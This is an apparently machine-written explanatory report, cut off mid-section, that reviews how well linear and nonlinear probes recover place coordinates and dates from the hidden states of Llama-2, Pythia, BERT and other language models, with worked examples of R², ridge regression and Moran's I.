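# Reading place and time from model activations: what holds across model families, languages and sizes

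## What does it mean to read a place or a date out of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what those numbers stand for. Researchers use probing to find out what information the numbers hold. They run many inputs through the model, save the numbers, and check whether a simple statistical model can predict a known fact about each input from those numbers alone. People have used probing to look for grammar, sentiment and the state of a board game. This report is about using it to look for the location of a place and the date of a person, a work or an event.

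The best-known result of this kind comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave names such as "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra" to Meta's Llama-2 language models and fitted a linear regression to the models' internal numbers. The regression could predict a place's latitude and longitude, or the year a person died, even for names that were not used to fit it. Researchers dispute whether such models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something more coherent that reflects the real world, and Gurnee and Tegmark took their result as evidence for the second view. They claimed to have found basic ingredients of a world model, but left open whether the models have a complete one.

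Not everyone found this surprising. In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, a newsletter piece on the paper, Ruder pointed out that much older word vectors already carried geographic relations. The standard example is that the vector for Paris, minus the one for France, plus the one for Italy, is close to the one for Rome. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) recounts another precedent, in which Louwerse and Benesh predicted the coordinates of places in Middle-earth just from which words occur together in *The Lord of the Rings*. Text was therefore known to carry geographic information before 2023. The 2023 paper added greater accuracy and a larger test, with tens of thousands of names instead of a few hundred well-known cities.

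### From a name to a list of numbers

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are frequent words and fragments of words. Most place names and personal names are split into several tokens. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) re-analyzed the same names and found that the tokenizer of Pythia, an open family of research models, splits 97% of them into more than one token. The median across all the names is three.

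Each token then gets a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. That vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smallest model. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, write out what one layer does to the vectors $x^{(l)}$ it receives:

$$h^{(l)} = x^{(l)} + \mathrm{MHA}(x^{(l)}), \qquad x^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}(h^{(l)})$$

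MHA is multi-head attention, the step that brings in information from other tokens. MLP is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The model adds both results to the existing vector, which is why researchers call the running total the residual stream. Its value for one token after a given layer is the hidden state, or activation.

In Llama-2, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The hidden state at "St." in "St. Peter's Basilica" is therefore the same whether the text goes on to name a church in Rome or a city in Florida. Within a name, only the hidden state at the last token can draw on the complete name, and that is where Gurnee and Tegmark take their measurement. The layer also matters, because before any attention, at what Barenholtz labels layer 0, the vector at this position is just the stored vector for the last token.

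### Fitting the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark run every name in a dataset through the model and save the hidden state at the name's last token after each layer. For one layer, this gives a matrix $A$ with one row per name and one column per number in the hidden state. A second matrix $Y$ holds the true values, with two columns for latitude and longitude or one column for a date. They fit a ridge regression to predict $Y$ from $A$ on some of the names and test it on the rest, which is 20% of the names for the world places. They fit a separate probe for each layer and leave the language model unchanged.

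Ridge regression looks for the weights $W$ that solve

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty on large weights, scaled by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary least squares.

The penalty pulls predictions towards the average. Suppose three places lie at latitudes 10, 30 and 50, and the hidden state is a single number with the values −1, 0 and 1 for these places. Measured from the average latitude of 30, the targets are −20, 0 and 20, so the formula gives a weight of 40/(2 + λ). Without a penalty, the weight is 20 and the fit is exact. With λ = 2, the weight drops to 10 and the predicted latitudes become 20, 30 and 40, which are still in the right order but spread only half as far from the average.

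The penalty only worsens the fit on three clean points, but it can help when there are thousands of columns. About 31,700 world places remain for fitting, and each coordinate has 4,096 to 8,192 weights to adjust. With that many weights, an unpenalised regression can fit accidental features of the training names and then do worse on new ones. Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ using only the training names, by leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how well the regression predicts each name when fitted to all the others. Ridge regression has a shortcut for computing this without refitting tens of thousands of times.

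If the predictions on test names are good, the quantity is decodable from that layer, meaning that a regression can extract it. This does not show that the model ever uses the information when it produces text, a point Gurnee and Tegmark make when they introduce the method.

The experimenter also chooses what the probe predicts. Latitude and longitude are convenient, but longitude jumps at the 180th meridian. Two islands on either side of it may be neighbours and still differ by almost 360 degrees, so a linear probe is penalised for placing them together. *There is a globe in your LLM*, a forum post that follows up the Llama-2 result, instead uses probes to predict three coordinates of a point on a globe. Those three are not linear functions of latitude and longitude. A good score on one set of coordinates therefore doesn't show which format, if any, the model uses.

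### What the scores measure

Most results in this literature come as R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the mean of the true values. If a probe predicts 14, 28 and 46 for the three latitudes from before, 10, 30 and 50, its errors are 4, 2 and 4 degrees, and their squares sum to 36. The squared distances of the true values from their mean sum to 800, so R² is 1 − 36/800, or 0.955. A degree of latitude is about 111 km, so the probe is off by roughly 220 to 440 km despite its high score. A probe that always predicts the mean, 30, scores 0, and one that reverses north and south, predicting 50, 30 and 10, scores −3.

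R² depends on the spread of the places as much as on the size of the errors. If the errors stay at 4, 2 and 4 degrees but the true latitudes change to 28, 30 and 32, R² falls from 0.955 to −3.5. An R² for the whole world therefore can't be compared directly with an R² for a single city. A probe for New York can get a poor R² with errors of only a few kilometres, which would be excellent on a world map.

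Spearman rank correlation depends only on the order of the predictions. The shrunken predictions from the toy case above (20, 30 and 40 for places at 10, 30 and 50) have a perfect Spearman correlation of 1 but an R² of only 0.75. A gap like this means that the probe predicts the order correctly but gets the distances wrong.

Gurnee and Tegmark also introduce the proximity error. For each test entity, it is the fraction of entities whose predicted locations are closer to that entity's true location than its own prediction is. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They use it because the same error in kilometres matters more in some places than in others. An error of 500 km spans several large cities on the East Coast of the United States, but may span few or none in Siberia. In the example with 14, 28 and 46, the proximity error is zero for all three places because no other prediction is closer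 to any place's true location than its own.

There is a further difficulty with reading a raw R², which Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, sets out in general form. Garg proposes to read every probe score between a floor, the R² that some declared set of simple inputs already reaches, and a ceiling, the most that the full input could support. The useful number is then how much of the gap the probe covers:

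$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg's test case is unrelated to geography, but its floor and ceiling for the probe's score are both known exactly. Small transformers learned to pool the results of several studies, and a probe estimated a quantity they need for weighting the studies. When the data changed, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about that quantity. The share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe covered rose from 78% to 82%. For place names, nobody knows the ceiling, but an obvious floor is how well the words in the name predict the location by themselves. For example, a "San" at the start of a name already narrows down the location a good deal.

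### The six datasets

Gurnee and Tegmark built and released three datasets of places and three of things with dates. Much of the later work uses the same files, so it inherits their peculiarities.

| Dataset | Entities | Contents | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | populated places, natural places, structures | DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia |
| US places | 29,997 | cities, counties, zip codes, colleges, natural places, structures | DBpedia and a census data aggregator |
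| New York places | 19,838 | schools, places of worship, transport, public housing and the like | the city's open-data portal |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000 | an existing dataset of notable people |
| Artworks | 31,321 | songs, films and books, 1950–2020 | DBpedia |
| Headlines | 28,389 | *New York Times* headlines, 2010–2020 | a public collection of headlines |

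The selection favours things that are likely to appear in a language model's training data. Gurnee and Tegmark included a world place or an artwork only if its Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views from 2018 to 2020. For historical figures, they kept the 350 most famous people who died in each decade, using each person's Wikidata entry number as a rough proxy for fame. They took headlines from news desks that report current events and excluded any with a question mark.

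Several choices keep the test from being too easy. About a quarter of the world places originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". A probe on the last token would have read the word "Iowa", so Gurnee and Tegmark changed such names to the form "Iowa's Dallas County". The state is still in the name, and attention can still carry that information to the last token. In the New York data, buildings in the same complex, such as a university or an airport, all go into either the training set or the test set. Works by the same author or musician also stay together. Otherwise a probe could place a test item correctly just because it resembles related items in the training set.

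They could not remove the bias of the source. The place names come only from English Wikipedia, which covers the English-speaking world more thoroughly than the rest, and the page-view filter probably strengthens this bias. The types of place are also unevenly spread across countries. The United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the data than any other country, so a probe could improve its score by learning that stations tend to be British. A high average R² on these names mostly measures how well the probe locates places that readers of English look up.

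### What the probes recovered from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Their main results use hidden states from 60% of the way through each model's layers, because accuracy rises through the first half of the layers and then levels off. The table gives R² on test names from each of the three sets of places, for both the linear probe and a nonlinear one.

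| Model | Probe | World | US | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| | nonlinear | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | linear | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| | nonlinear | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |
| | nonlinear | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 |

The square root of 1 − R² is the typical error as a fraction of the spread of the true values. For the world places, that is about 34% with the smallest model and 30% with the largest, so a tenfold increase in parameters improves precision fairly modestly. For New York, the largest model's typical error is still about 80% of the spread, not much better than guessing the middle of the city every time. Barenholtz found that half of the world predictions from Llama-2-7B fall within about 760 km of the true place, on a subset of somewhat easier names where R² is close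 to 0.9. That is accurate enough to tell Spain from Poland, but often not from Portugal.

New York is also where going from 13 to 70 billion parameters helps most. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that large enough models might eventually form detailed spatial models of single cities. Three models are weak evidence for that, and many of the entities are schools and housing blocks that the training text may barely mention.

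The nonlinear probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, so it can fit relationships that a linear regression cannot. If the models stored location in a form that a linear probe reads poorly, the nonlinear probe should have done much better. It gains only 0.015 to 0.020 on the world places and at most 0.020 on the US places. On New York it does worse than the linear probe with all three models, presumably because it overfits. Its results on dates are no more favorable; on headlines with Llama-2-7B, it scores 0.467, against 0.564 for the linear probe. Gurnee and Tegmark read this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable". The weaker claim is safer, because the comparison shows only that a linear probe loses almost nothing against this particular nonlinear one.

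A linear probe that can recover coordinates may not be able to recover quantities computed from them. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that a linear probe recovered the positions of individual points of interest, but reached an R² of only 0.20 when predicting the distance between two points from their concatenated hidden states. Geometry alone makes this likely, because distance involves squares and a square root of coordinate differences, and no weighted sum of coordinates can reproduce it, even if every coordinate is known perfectly.

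Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a linear probe with thousands of weights can still memorise a good deal. As a check, they reduced the hidden states to their largest principal components, the directions along which the states vary most, and fitted probes with a hundredth to a thousandth of the parameters. As they added components, Spearman correlation rose much faster than R². They interpret this to mean that the largest components already contain the order of places, and that the remaining weights mostly convert the model's own scale into degrees. This fits the difference between the two measures, although a rough sorting by region would also produce a decent rank correlation.

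They also tested whether one set of probe weights works for different types of place, since a probe might learn one direction for the latitude of cities and an unrelated one for the latitude of lakes. They fitted probes with one type of entity left out and tested them on that type. With Llama-2-70B, the proximity error rose from 0.113 to 0.147 on the world places, from 0.173 to 0.203 on the US places and from 0.266 to 0.322 in New York. These errors are still well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the weights largely carry over. Leaving out whole countries is a harder test and raises the error more.

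### Does the wording around the name matter?

In the basic set-up, the model gets only the name and a special token that marks the beginning of a text. Gurnee and Tegmark compared this with several alternatives. They put a question before the name, such as one asking for the place's latitude and longitude. For the US and New York places, they tried questions that mention the country or the city, which should help with an ambiguous name like "City Hall". They also tried putting ten random tokens before the name, and writing the name in all capital letters.

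Asking for the location or giving hints made little or no difference. This makes sense because a model that predicts text from left to right cannot use the words after a place name when processing it, so it helps to have common facts about the place available whatever the question turns out to be. Surprisingly, the random tokens lowered R² noticeably even though the name itself was intact. Capital letters also lowered it, but by less. They break a name into unfamiliar fragments, which probably disturbs the early layers where the model combines the pieces of a name. The only change that clearly helped was taking the hidden state at a full stop after a headline instead of at the headline's last word, which gave better date predictions.

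The result is robust to sensible changes of wording but less robust to noise. A difference in R² between two papers can therefore come from the text placed before the name.

### Space and time neurons

A regression constructs a probe's direction from outside the model, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence closer to what the model does. They searched for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and found some that track location or date fairly well across different types of entity. In Llama-2-7B, they fixed one "time neuron" at various values while the model completed the publication year of a famous song, film or book, and the predicted decade shifted. Setting a "space neuron" to zero made the model worse mainly at tasks such as naming a town's climate class. Because these experiments cover only a few neurons and hand-picked prompts, they show that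 the model uses some information about place and time but don't establish that it uses everything a probe can find.

### What counts as a replication

Saying that a probing result "replicates" can mean quite different things. The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, calls a result reproducible when the same analysis of the same data gives the same answer, and uses separate terms for cases where the data, the analysis or both change. Probing studies can also change the model under study, so it makes sense to sort them by how much they keep the same.

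The closest kind of repeat uses the same data and the same model. Barenholtz extracted hidden states from Llama-2-7B again, used the released names with their original training and test sets, and got an R² of 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, where Gurnee and Tegmark had reported 0.88 and 0.79. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the original results. The repeat does not test whether the datasets are a fair sample of the world, because both studies use them.

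Other studies keep the data and change the model. Godey and colleagues tested the world places on a range of other language models, some of them tiny, using the same kind of ridge probe on the last token of the name. Their version of the dataset differs in having 39,504 names, and they put each name in the question "Where is X in the world?". In a left-to-right model, only "Where is" can affect the hidden state at the name, because the other words come after it. In a model such as BERT, where attention runs in both directions, the whole question can affect it. If results match across models in this sort of study, the finding does not depend on something peculiar to Llama-2. It still rests on data with the same railway stations and page-view filter.

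In the loosest kind, researchers ask the same question about new material, sometimes with a new method. Locatelli and colleagues keep the ridge regression but feed in photographs from Flickr and a landmark collection and predict where they were taken. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, use the finished text vectors that companies sell through an online interface, so they have no access to layers, and they fit no regression. They take a few of the earliest and latest texts in a collection, such as State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019, subtract the average of one group from that of the other, and rank all the texts along the resulting line. This gives an order rather than dates, so there is no R² to compare with the Llama-2 figures.

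When a study with new data, a new model type and a new readout agrees with an earlier one, the agreement is stronger evidence than another run on the same files, since a quirk of one dataset or one model can hardly explain it. If the study finds a weaker signal instead, the result is less informative because any of the three changes could be responsible, and usually the only way to tell which is to make them one at a time.

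## Do the results hold in other text models, and do they improve with size?

Barenholtz matched the published Llama-2-7B scores to within about 0.01, although he chose the layer differently. He set aside a fifth of the training names, compared ten layers on them and chose layer 24 of 32, whereas the original procedure took the hidden states from 60% of the way through the model. The result evidently doesn't depend on using one particular layer.

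Pythia-2.8B has a different developer, tokenizer and training text from Llama-2-7B. The same procedure gave 0.74 for coordinates and 0.70 for year of death with Pythia-2.8B, against 0.87 and 0.78 with Llama-2-7B. Place and date can therefore be decoded outside the Llama-2 family, but less accurately from Pythia. On Barenholtz's subset of easier names, half of Pythia's predictions fall within about 1,190 km of the true place, compared with 760 km for Llama-2-7B, and its median error for year of death is 124 years instead of 84.

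Size alone may not explain the gap between Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B has two and a half times as many parameters, and the variance that the probe fails to explain is half as large for the world places and about a quarter smaller for year of death. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters within Llama-2 reduces the unexplained variance by only about a quarter for both, with R² for year of death rising from 0.785 to 0.835. Either the benefit of adding parameters shrinks quickly after the first few billion, or something else about Llama-2 helps. The obvious candidate is that it was trained on far more text than Pythia.

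### Families that share their training text

The Pythia models differ in size but learned from the same text, which allows a cleaner test of the effect of size. Godey and colleagues included them in the broadest comparison of text models so far. They ran the world places through five families that read from left to right (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo and Llama-2) and four families of encoders (BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3). An encoder attends to the text on both sides of a word and is trained to repair or check a text instead of continuing it.

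R² rises with size in all of these families. Even the smallest models produce a recognisable map, and the larger Llama-2 models reach the level that Gurnee and Tegmark reported. Godey and colleagues plot their scores without a table, so their curves are better evidence for the direction of the trend than for its slope. The Pythia curve is the most informative because all the Pythia models learned from the same collection of text, so extra training text can't explain the rise. The multilingual models mGPT and XLM-R score below comparable English ones.

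Encoders do about as well as left-to-right models of the same size, except for BERT, which does better. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, matches Pythia-1B, which is three times as large. Godey and colleagues call this unexpected and don't explain it.

BERT's lead may come from reading text in both directions, whereas Pythia reads only from left to right. At the place name, only BERT can use the words that follow, "in the world?", but they contain no hint about any particular place, so they probably matter little. It may matter more that all the tokens of a name can attend to one another in BERT but not in Pythia. But RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3 also have two-way attention and don't share BERT's lead, so it can't be the whole explanation.

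The training text seems a better explanation. BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words, roughly three quarters of them from English Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. A small model trained mostly on encyclopedia articles could well encode more about these names than a larger one trained on more varied text. Testing this would require training the same encoder on different text.

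### Why an earlier study found so little

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) had been more pessimistic about some of the same models. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, they probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for the locations of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants and judged that the models encode only limited geographic information.

They put each city into three short sentences, such as "He lives in X", and averaged the hidden states of the last four layers over all the tokens of the name. From these averages they predicted latitude and longitude with a small neural network and, separately, with Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero. They measured the error as the average distance in kilometres between the predicted and true locations. To find the error when there is nothing to learn, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities and refitted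 the probes, repeating this ten times.

| Model | Linear probe (km) | Linear probe, shuffled coordinates (km) | Neural-network probe (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 7,070 | 4,613 |
| RoBERTa, base | 4,148 | 6,894 | 4,278 |
| RoBERTa, large | 3,686 | 6,903 | 3,876 |
| BERT, base | 3,780 | 6,920 | 4,195 |
| BERT, large | 3,077 | 6,911 | 3,315 |

Liétard and colleagues describe an average error of 3,000 to 4,500 km as often good enough to find the right continent, but not much more.

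Some of the disagreement comes from how error is measured, because a probe can have a large average error in kilometres and still have a high R². With BERT-Large, the average error is 44.5% of the error with shuffled coordinates. R² uses squared errors, so if errors of every size shrank in that proportion, R² would be about 1 − 0.445², or 0.80. The same calculation for GPT-2 gives about 0.60. This conversion is crude, because R² is calculated in degrees instead of kilometres and gives large misses extra weight.

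The 2021 probes were also fitted with less data per weight, roughly three cities (about 2,800 cities for 768 or 1,024 weights per coordinate), while Gurnee and Tegmark had almost eight places per weight with Llama-2-7B. Liétard and colleagues used a fixed penalty strength instead of tuning it for each model, although the same penalty has a stronger effect when a model's hidden states contain smaller numbers. Averaging over the tokens of a name also puts GPT-2 at a disadvantage, because the average includes hidden states computed before the model has received the full name.

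The remaining difference is model size. BERT-Large has about a twentieth as many parameters as Llama-2-7B, and "limited" was a fair description of what probes could get out of models that small. Liétard and colleagues agree with the later work that larger models do better. With the linear probe, the error is 19% lower for BERT-Large than for BERT-Base, and 11% lower for RoBERTa-Large than for RoBERTa-Base.

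Their other measures improve less clearly with size. A classifier trained to decide whether two countries share a border was right more than 80% of the time with every model, against about 50% with shuffled answers, but the large versions were only two or three points better than the base ones. They also compared the hidden states of cities directly, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In every model, cities in the same country were more alike than cities in different countries. This gap widened with size in BERT, from 0.06 to 0.12, but narrowed in RoBERTa, from 0.03 to 0.01. Fitted probes reliably extract location better from larger models, but this improvement need not appear in the raw similarity between cities.

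### Could wider hidden states explain the rise?

Larger models usually have wider hidden states, which give the probe more parameters to fit. Some of the rise in R² might therefore come from those extra parameters and not from anything the larger model has learned.

Godey and colleagues tried to rule this out by joining each hidden state to a copy of itself, which doubles the number of columns without adding information. The scores became slightly worse for every model, and they concluded that width alone was not the cause. But this control could hardly have come out differently. If $h$ is the hidden state and the two halves of the doubled vector get weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the prediction is

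$$h \cdot w_1 + h \cdot w_2 = h \cdot (w_1 + w_2)$$

Only the sum of the weights matters, so the doubled vector supports exactly the same predictions as the original. The one thing that changes is the penalty. For a given sum $w$, the ridge penalty is smallest when each half gets $w/2$, and it then equals

$$\lambda\left(\|w/2\|^2 + \|w/2\|^2\right) = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

Joining the vector to a copy of itself is therefore the same as halving λ. If the penalty was already a little weak, halving it should make the score slightly worse. Unlike a hidden state that is really wider, the copy gives the probe no new directions to use.

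In a better control, Barenholtz narrowed the wide hidden states to their 300 largest principal components, computed from the training names only, and refitted the probes. The table gives R² only for test names that also have a static word vector in the set he used for comparison, so the values differ slightly from those for all the names.

| Model | Columns | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
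|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | all | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B | 300 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-2.8B | all | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 300 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Removing more than nine tenths of Llama-2-7B's columns lowers its score by only 0.01 to 0.02. With 300 columns each, Llama-2-7B leads Pythia by 0.12 for latitude and 0.09 for longitude, the same as when both models keep all their columns, so Llama's extra columns can't explain its lead.

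The discarded components contain some of the finer detail. Barenholtz also measured how well the probes order places within a country, by subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlating what was left. For Llama-2-7B, discarding the components lowers that correlation from 0.35 to 0.29 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.18 for longitude. R² barely drops because most of the variance in the world places lies between countries.

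Two models from different families are weak evidence for a general claim about size. Applying the same reduction to every size of Pythia would test Godey and colleagues' curves more directly, but it would still address only the advantage that width gives the probe. A wider model may also store more about places because it has more room, and that would be a real effect of size.

### Changing the hidden states to see what the model does

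Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, asked whether models smaller than Llama-2 also use the location that a probe can read. They tested DeBERTa-v2, an encoder with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, a left-to-right model with 1.3 billion. They took cities from a public list of world cities, keeping only the 100 countries with the most entries. They gave the models prompts of the form "The latitude and longitude of X is" and averaged the hidden states over all tokens. They added the administrative district to distinguish cities with the same name, as in "London, Ontario", but this makes the task easier because the district is a clue to the location.

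Before fitting any probe, they checked whether countries that are far apart on the globe also have hidden states that are far apart. For each country, they ranked the others by each distance and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average was 0.20 to 0.21, which means about 60% of the pairs agreed and 40% did not. They did not consider this result conclusive.

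Probes recovered location more clearly, placing cities from the United States, Britain, China and Japan in roughly the right parts of the map. Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark, Chen and colleagues found that nonlinear probes did consistently better than linear ones, especially with GPT-Neo. This difference is hard to interpret because the set-ups also differed. Chen and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens instead of taking the last token of the name, and for this comparison they trained probes to minimise distance along the Earth's surface instead of squared error in degrees. A small model may store location less linearly, or a nonlinear probe may handle the averaging and the curved surface better.

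To test whether the model uses the location information in its hidden states, they used calculus to find the direction in which to nudge each state so that a probe's predicted location moved closer to the truth. They nudged intermediate hidden states in this direction and passed the result through the remaining layers. A separate classifier, trained to name a city's country from the last layer, then became more accurate. Nudges in the opposite direction made it less accurate, and random ones had no effect. When they pushed the hidden state for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer.

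That classifier is not part of the model, so Chen and colleagues also looked at GPT-Neo's own next word after "X is located in the country of". Eighty steps towards the true location raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while eighty steps away from it lowered accuracy by 50 points, to almost zero. They suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do, so better coordinates helped little while worse ones greatly reduced accuracy.

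The lopsided result has a simpler explanation too. If a linear probe is trained on squared error and each step changes the error by 10%, eighty steps towards the truth shrink the error to almost nothing, and the hidden state stops changing. Eighty steps away multiply the error by $1.1^{80}$, or about 2,000, so a latitude that was 5 degrees off ends up 10,000 degrees off. No place on Earth corresponds to such a hidden state, and the model has never processed anything like it. The collapse in accuracy may show only that the later layers can't handle extreme inputs. A random push of the same size would help settle this, but Chen and colleagues don't report one for the next-word test.

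The small gain is the better evidence because it comes from a bounded change in a specific direction and recurred over 100 repetitions. It suggests that GPT-Neo makes some use of the direction the probe found. The Tokyo example also suggests this, although it relies on selected cities and an outside classifier.

### Neurons whose values follow the map

A model can encode geography in ways that a coordinate probe does not capture, such as a neuron that is active for large cities or for one corner of a country. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) looked for such patterns in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They used 6,294 place names from the United Kingdom, 9,959 from Italy and 4,090 from New York and three neighbouring states. They recorded the values of individual neurons just after the attention step in three layers and averaged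 them over the tokens of each prompt.

Instead of fitting a probe, they calculated Moran's I, a standard measure in geography of whether nearby places have similar values:

$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

$x_i$ is the neuron's value for place $i$, $n$ is the number of places, and in the simplest version $w_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. If four towns lie along a road and a neuron's values for them are 1, 1, 5 and 5, the mean is 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are alike, and I is 0.33. If the values alternate, 1, 5, 1, 5, I is −1. Values scattered at random over many places give an I close to 0.

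De Sabbata and colleagues counted a neuron as spatially patterned if its Moran's I was at least 0.3 and statistically significant. At the three layers, 1,841 of the 12,288 neurons (15%) qualified. This share can't be converted into an R², because a neuron can have a strong regional pattern without tracking latitude or longitude.

The prompts also inflate it. To avoid confusion between places with the same name, De Sabbata and colleagues added the region to each prompt, such as the Italian province or the American state. In the toy example, if the first two towns are in one province and the last two in another, a neuron that responds only to the province's name would get the values 1, 1, 5 and 5 and pass the threshold. The researchers expected some similarity of this kind, so the patterns that cut across the named regions are more interesting. One neuron's values rise steadily from the north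 of Italy to the south, although no prompt mentions north or south. Another neuron's values are high in East Anglia and the East Midlands but low in London, Birmingham and Manchester.

Most of these neurons respond to several unrelated areas. De Sabbata and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the 4,096 values at the middle layer as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. They hoped each feature would stand for one recognisable thing, and some seem to. One is active across southern Italy, and another for large cities, including New York, London and Milan. But a third is active around both Venice and Liverpool, for no clear reason.

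Only 67 of the 32,768 features passed the same threshold. De Sabbata and colleagues take this as a sign that geographic information is sparse and diffuse in the model. However, 99.5% of the features were zero for every place name. Only about 150 were ever active, and 67 is a large share of those. The low overall percentage probably reflects an oversized autoencoder more than a lack of geographic information in Mistral.

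### Newer open models

Evidence on newer families comes mostly from studies with other aims. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its parameters. They reversed the usual task by giving the models a location in Los Angeles or London and having them describe the area, with Airbnb listings as the reference.

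Without further training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B did worse on this task than a baseline that picks a listing at random, and Gemma-4-12B did only slightly better than the baseline. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models know little about geography within the two cities. That would fit Gurnee and Tegmark's low R² for New York, but the comparison with the random baseline is somewhat unfair to the models. The baseline uses real listings, which have the right style and vocabulary, and both of Chu and colleagues' scores reward similar wording.

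They then trained the models on the listings and probed them layer by layer. The hidden states appeared better organised by location when the model received the location as a continuous code instead of digits. Because the location was part of the input, this is evidence about how the models process coordinates, but little evidence about what they can retrieve from a place name.

The same caution applies to *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, which includes probes of Llama-3.2-1B. The paper tests whether a model can build a map from descriptions of how places relate to their surroundings, not whether it has learned real geography from ordinary text. Nonlinear probes predicted coordinates more accurately than linear ones, as Chen and colleagues also found.

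Even new probing methods tend to be tested on the older Llama-2 models. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses Llama-2-7B with 17,381 of Gurnee and Tegmark's US places and 29,503 of their artworks. Its "Manifold Probe" looks for smooth functions of the year or the coordinates that a linear map can predict well from the hidden states, instead of taking the year or the coordinates as fixed targets. This could reveal a format that an ordinary coordinate probe misses, such as a curve that bends through several dimensions as the years pass, but results from Llama-2-7B alone can't show whether the same curve exists in another model family.

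R² values on the released world places are hard to find for Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, as well as for mixture-of-experts and state-space models. The evidence that R² rises with size therefore comes from models released between 2018 and 2023. The rise probably continues in newer transformers, which share the same basic design and have usually seen more text. State-space models would be a more informative test, because they have to combine the pieces of a name using a running summary of the text instead of attending back to earlier tokens.

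## At which layers can place and time be read?

Most of the scores so far come from one layer per model. A layer curve plots R² against layer depth. Gurnee and Tegmark plotted these curves on all six of their datasets for three sizes of Llama-2 and six sizes of Pythia (160 million to 6.9 billion parameters).

For both places and dates, R² rises smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levels off. Larger models reach a higher plateau, but at about the same relative depth.

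The plateau starts at very different layer numbers across models. The smallest of these Pythia models has 12 layers and Llama-2-70B has 80, so the halfway point is layer 6 in one and layer 40 in the other. Relative depth is therefore the better guide across model sizes. The Pythia family would allow a sharper check, because the 1B model has 16 layers while the smaller 410M model has 24. If relative depth matters, the 1B model's curve should level off about four layers earlier. The general description of the curves implies this, but Gurnee and Tegmark don't discuss the pair.

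### Putting a name together and adding facts to it

As a possible explanation for the rise, Gurnee and Tegmark cite research by Meng, Geva and their colleagues on how language models recall facts. It indicates that the MLP steps in early-to-middle layers output information about a subject, typically at the last token of its name. Earlier attention steps must already have brought the rest of the name to that token.

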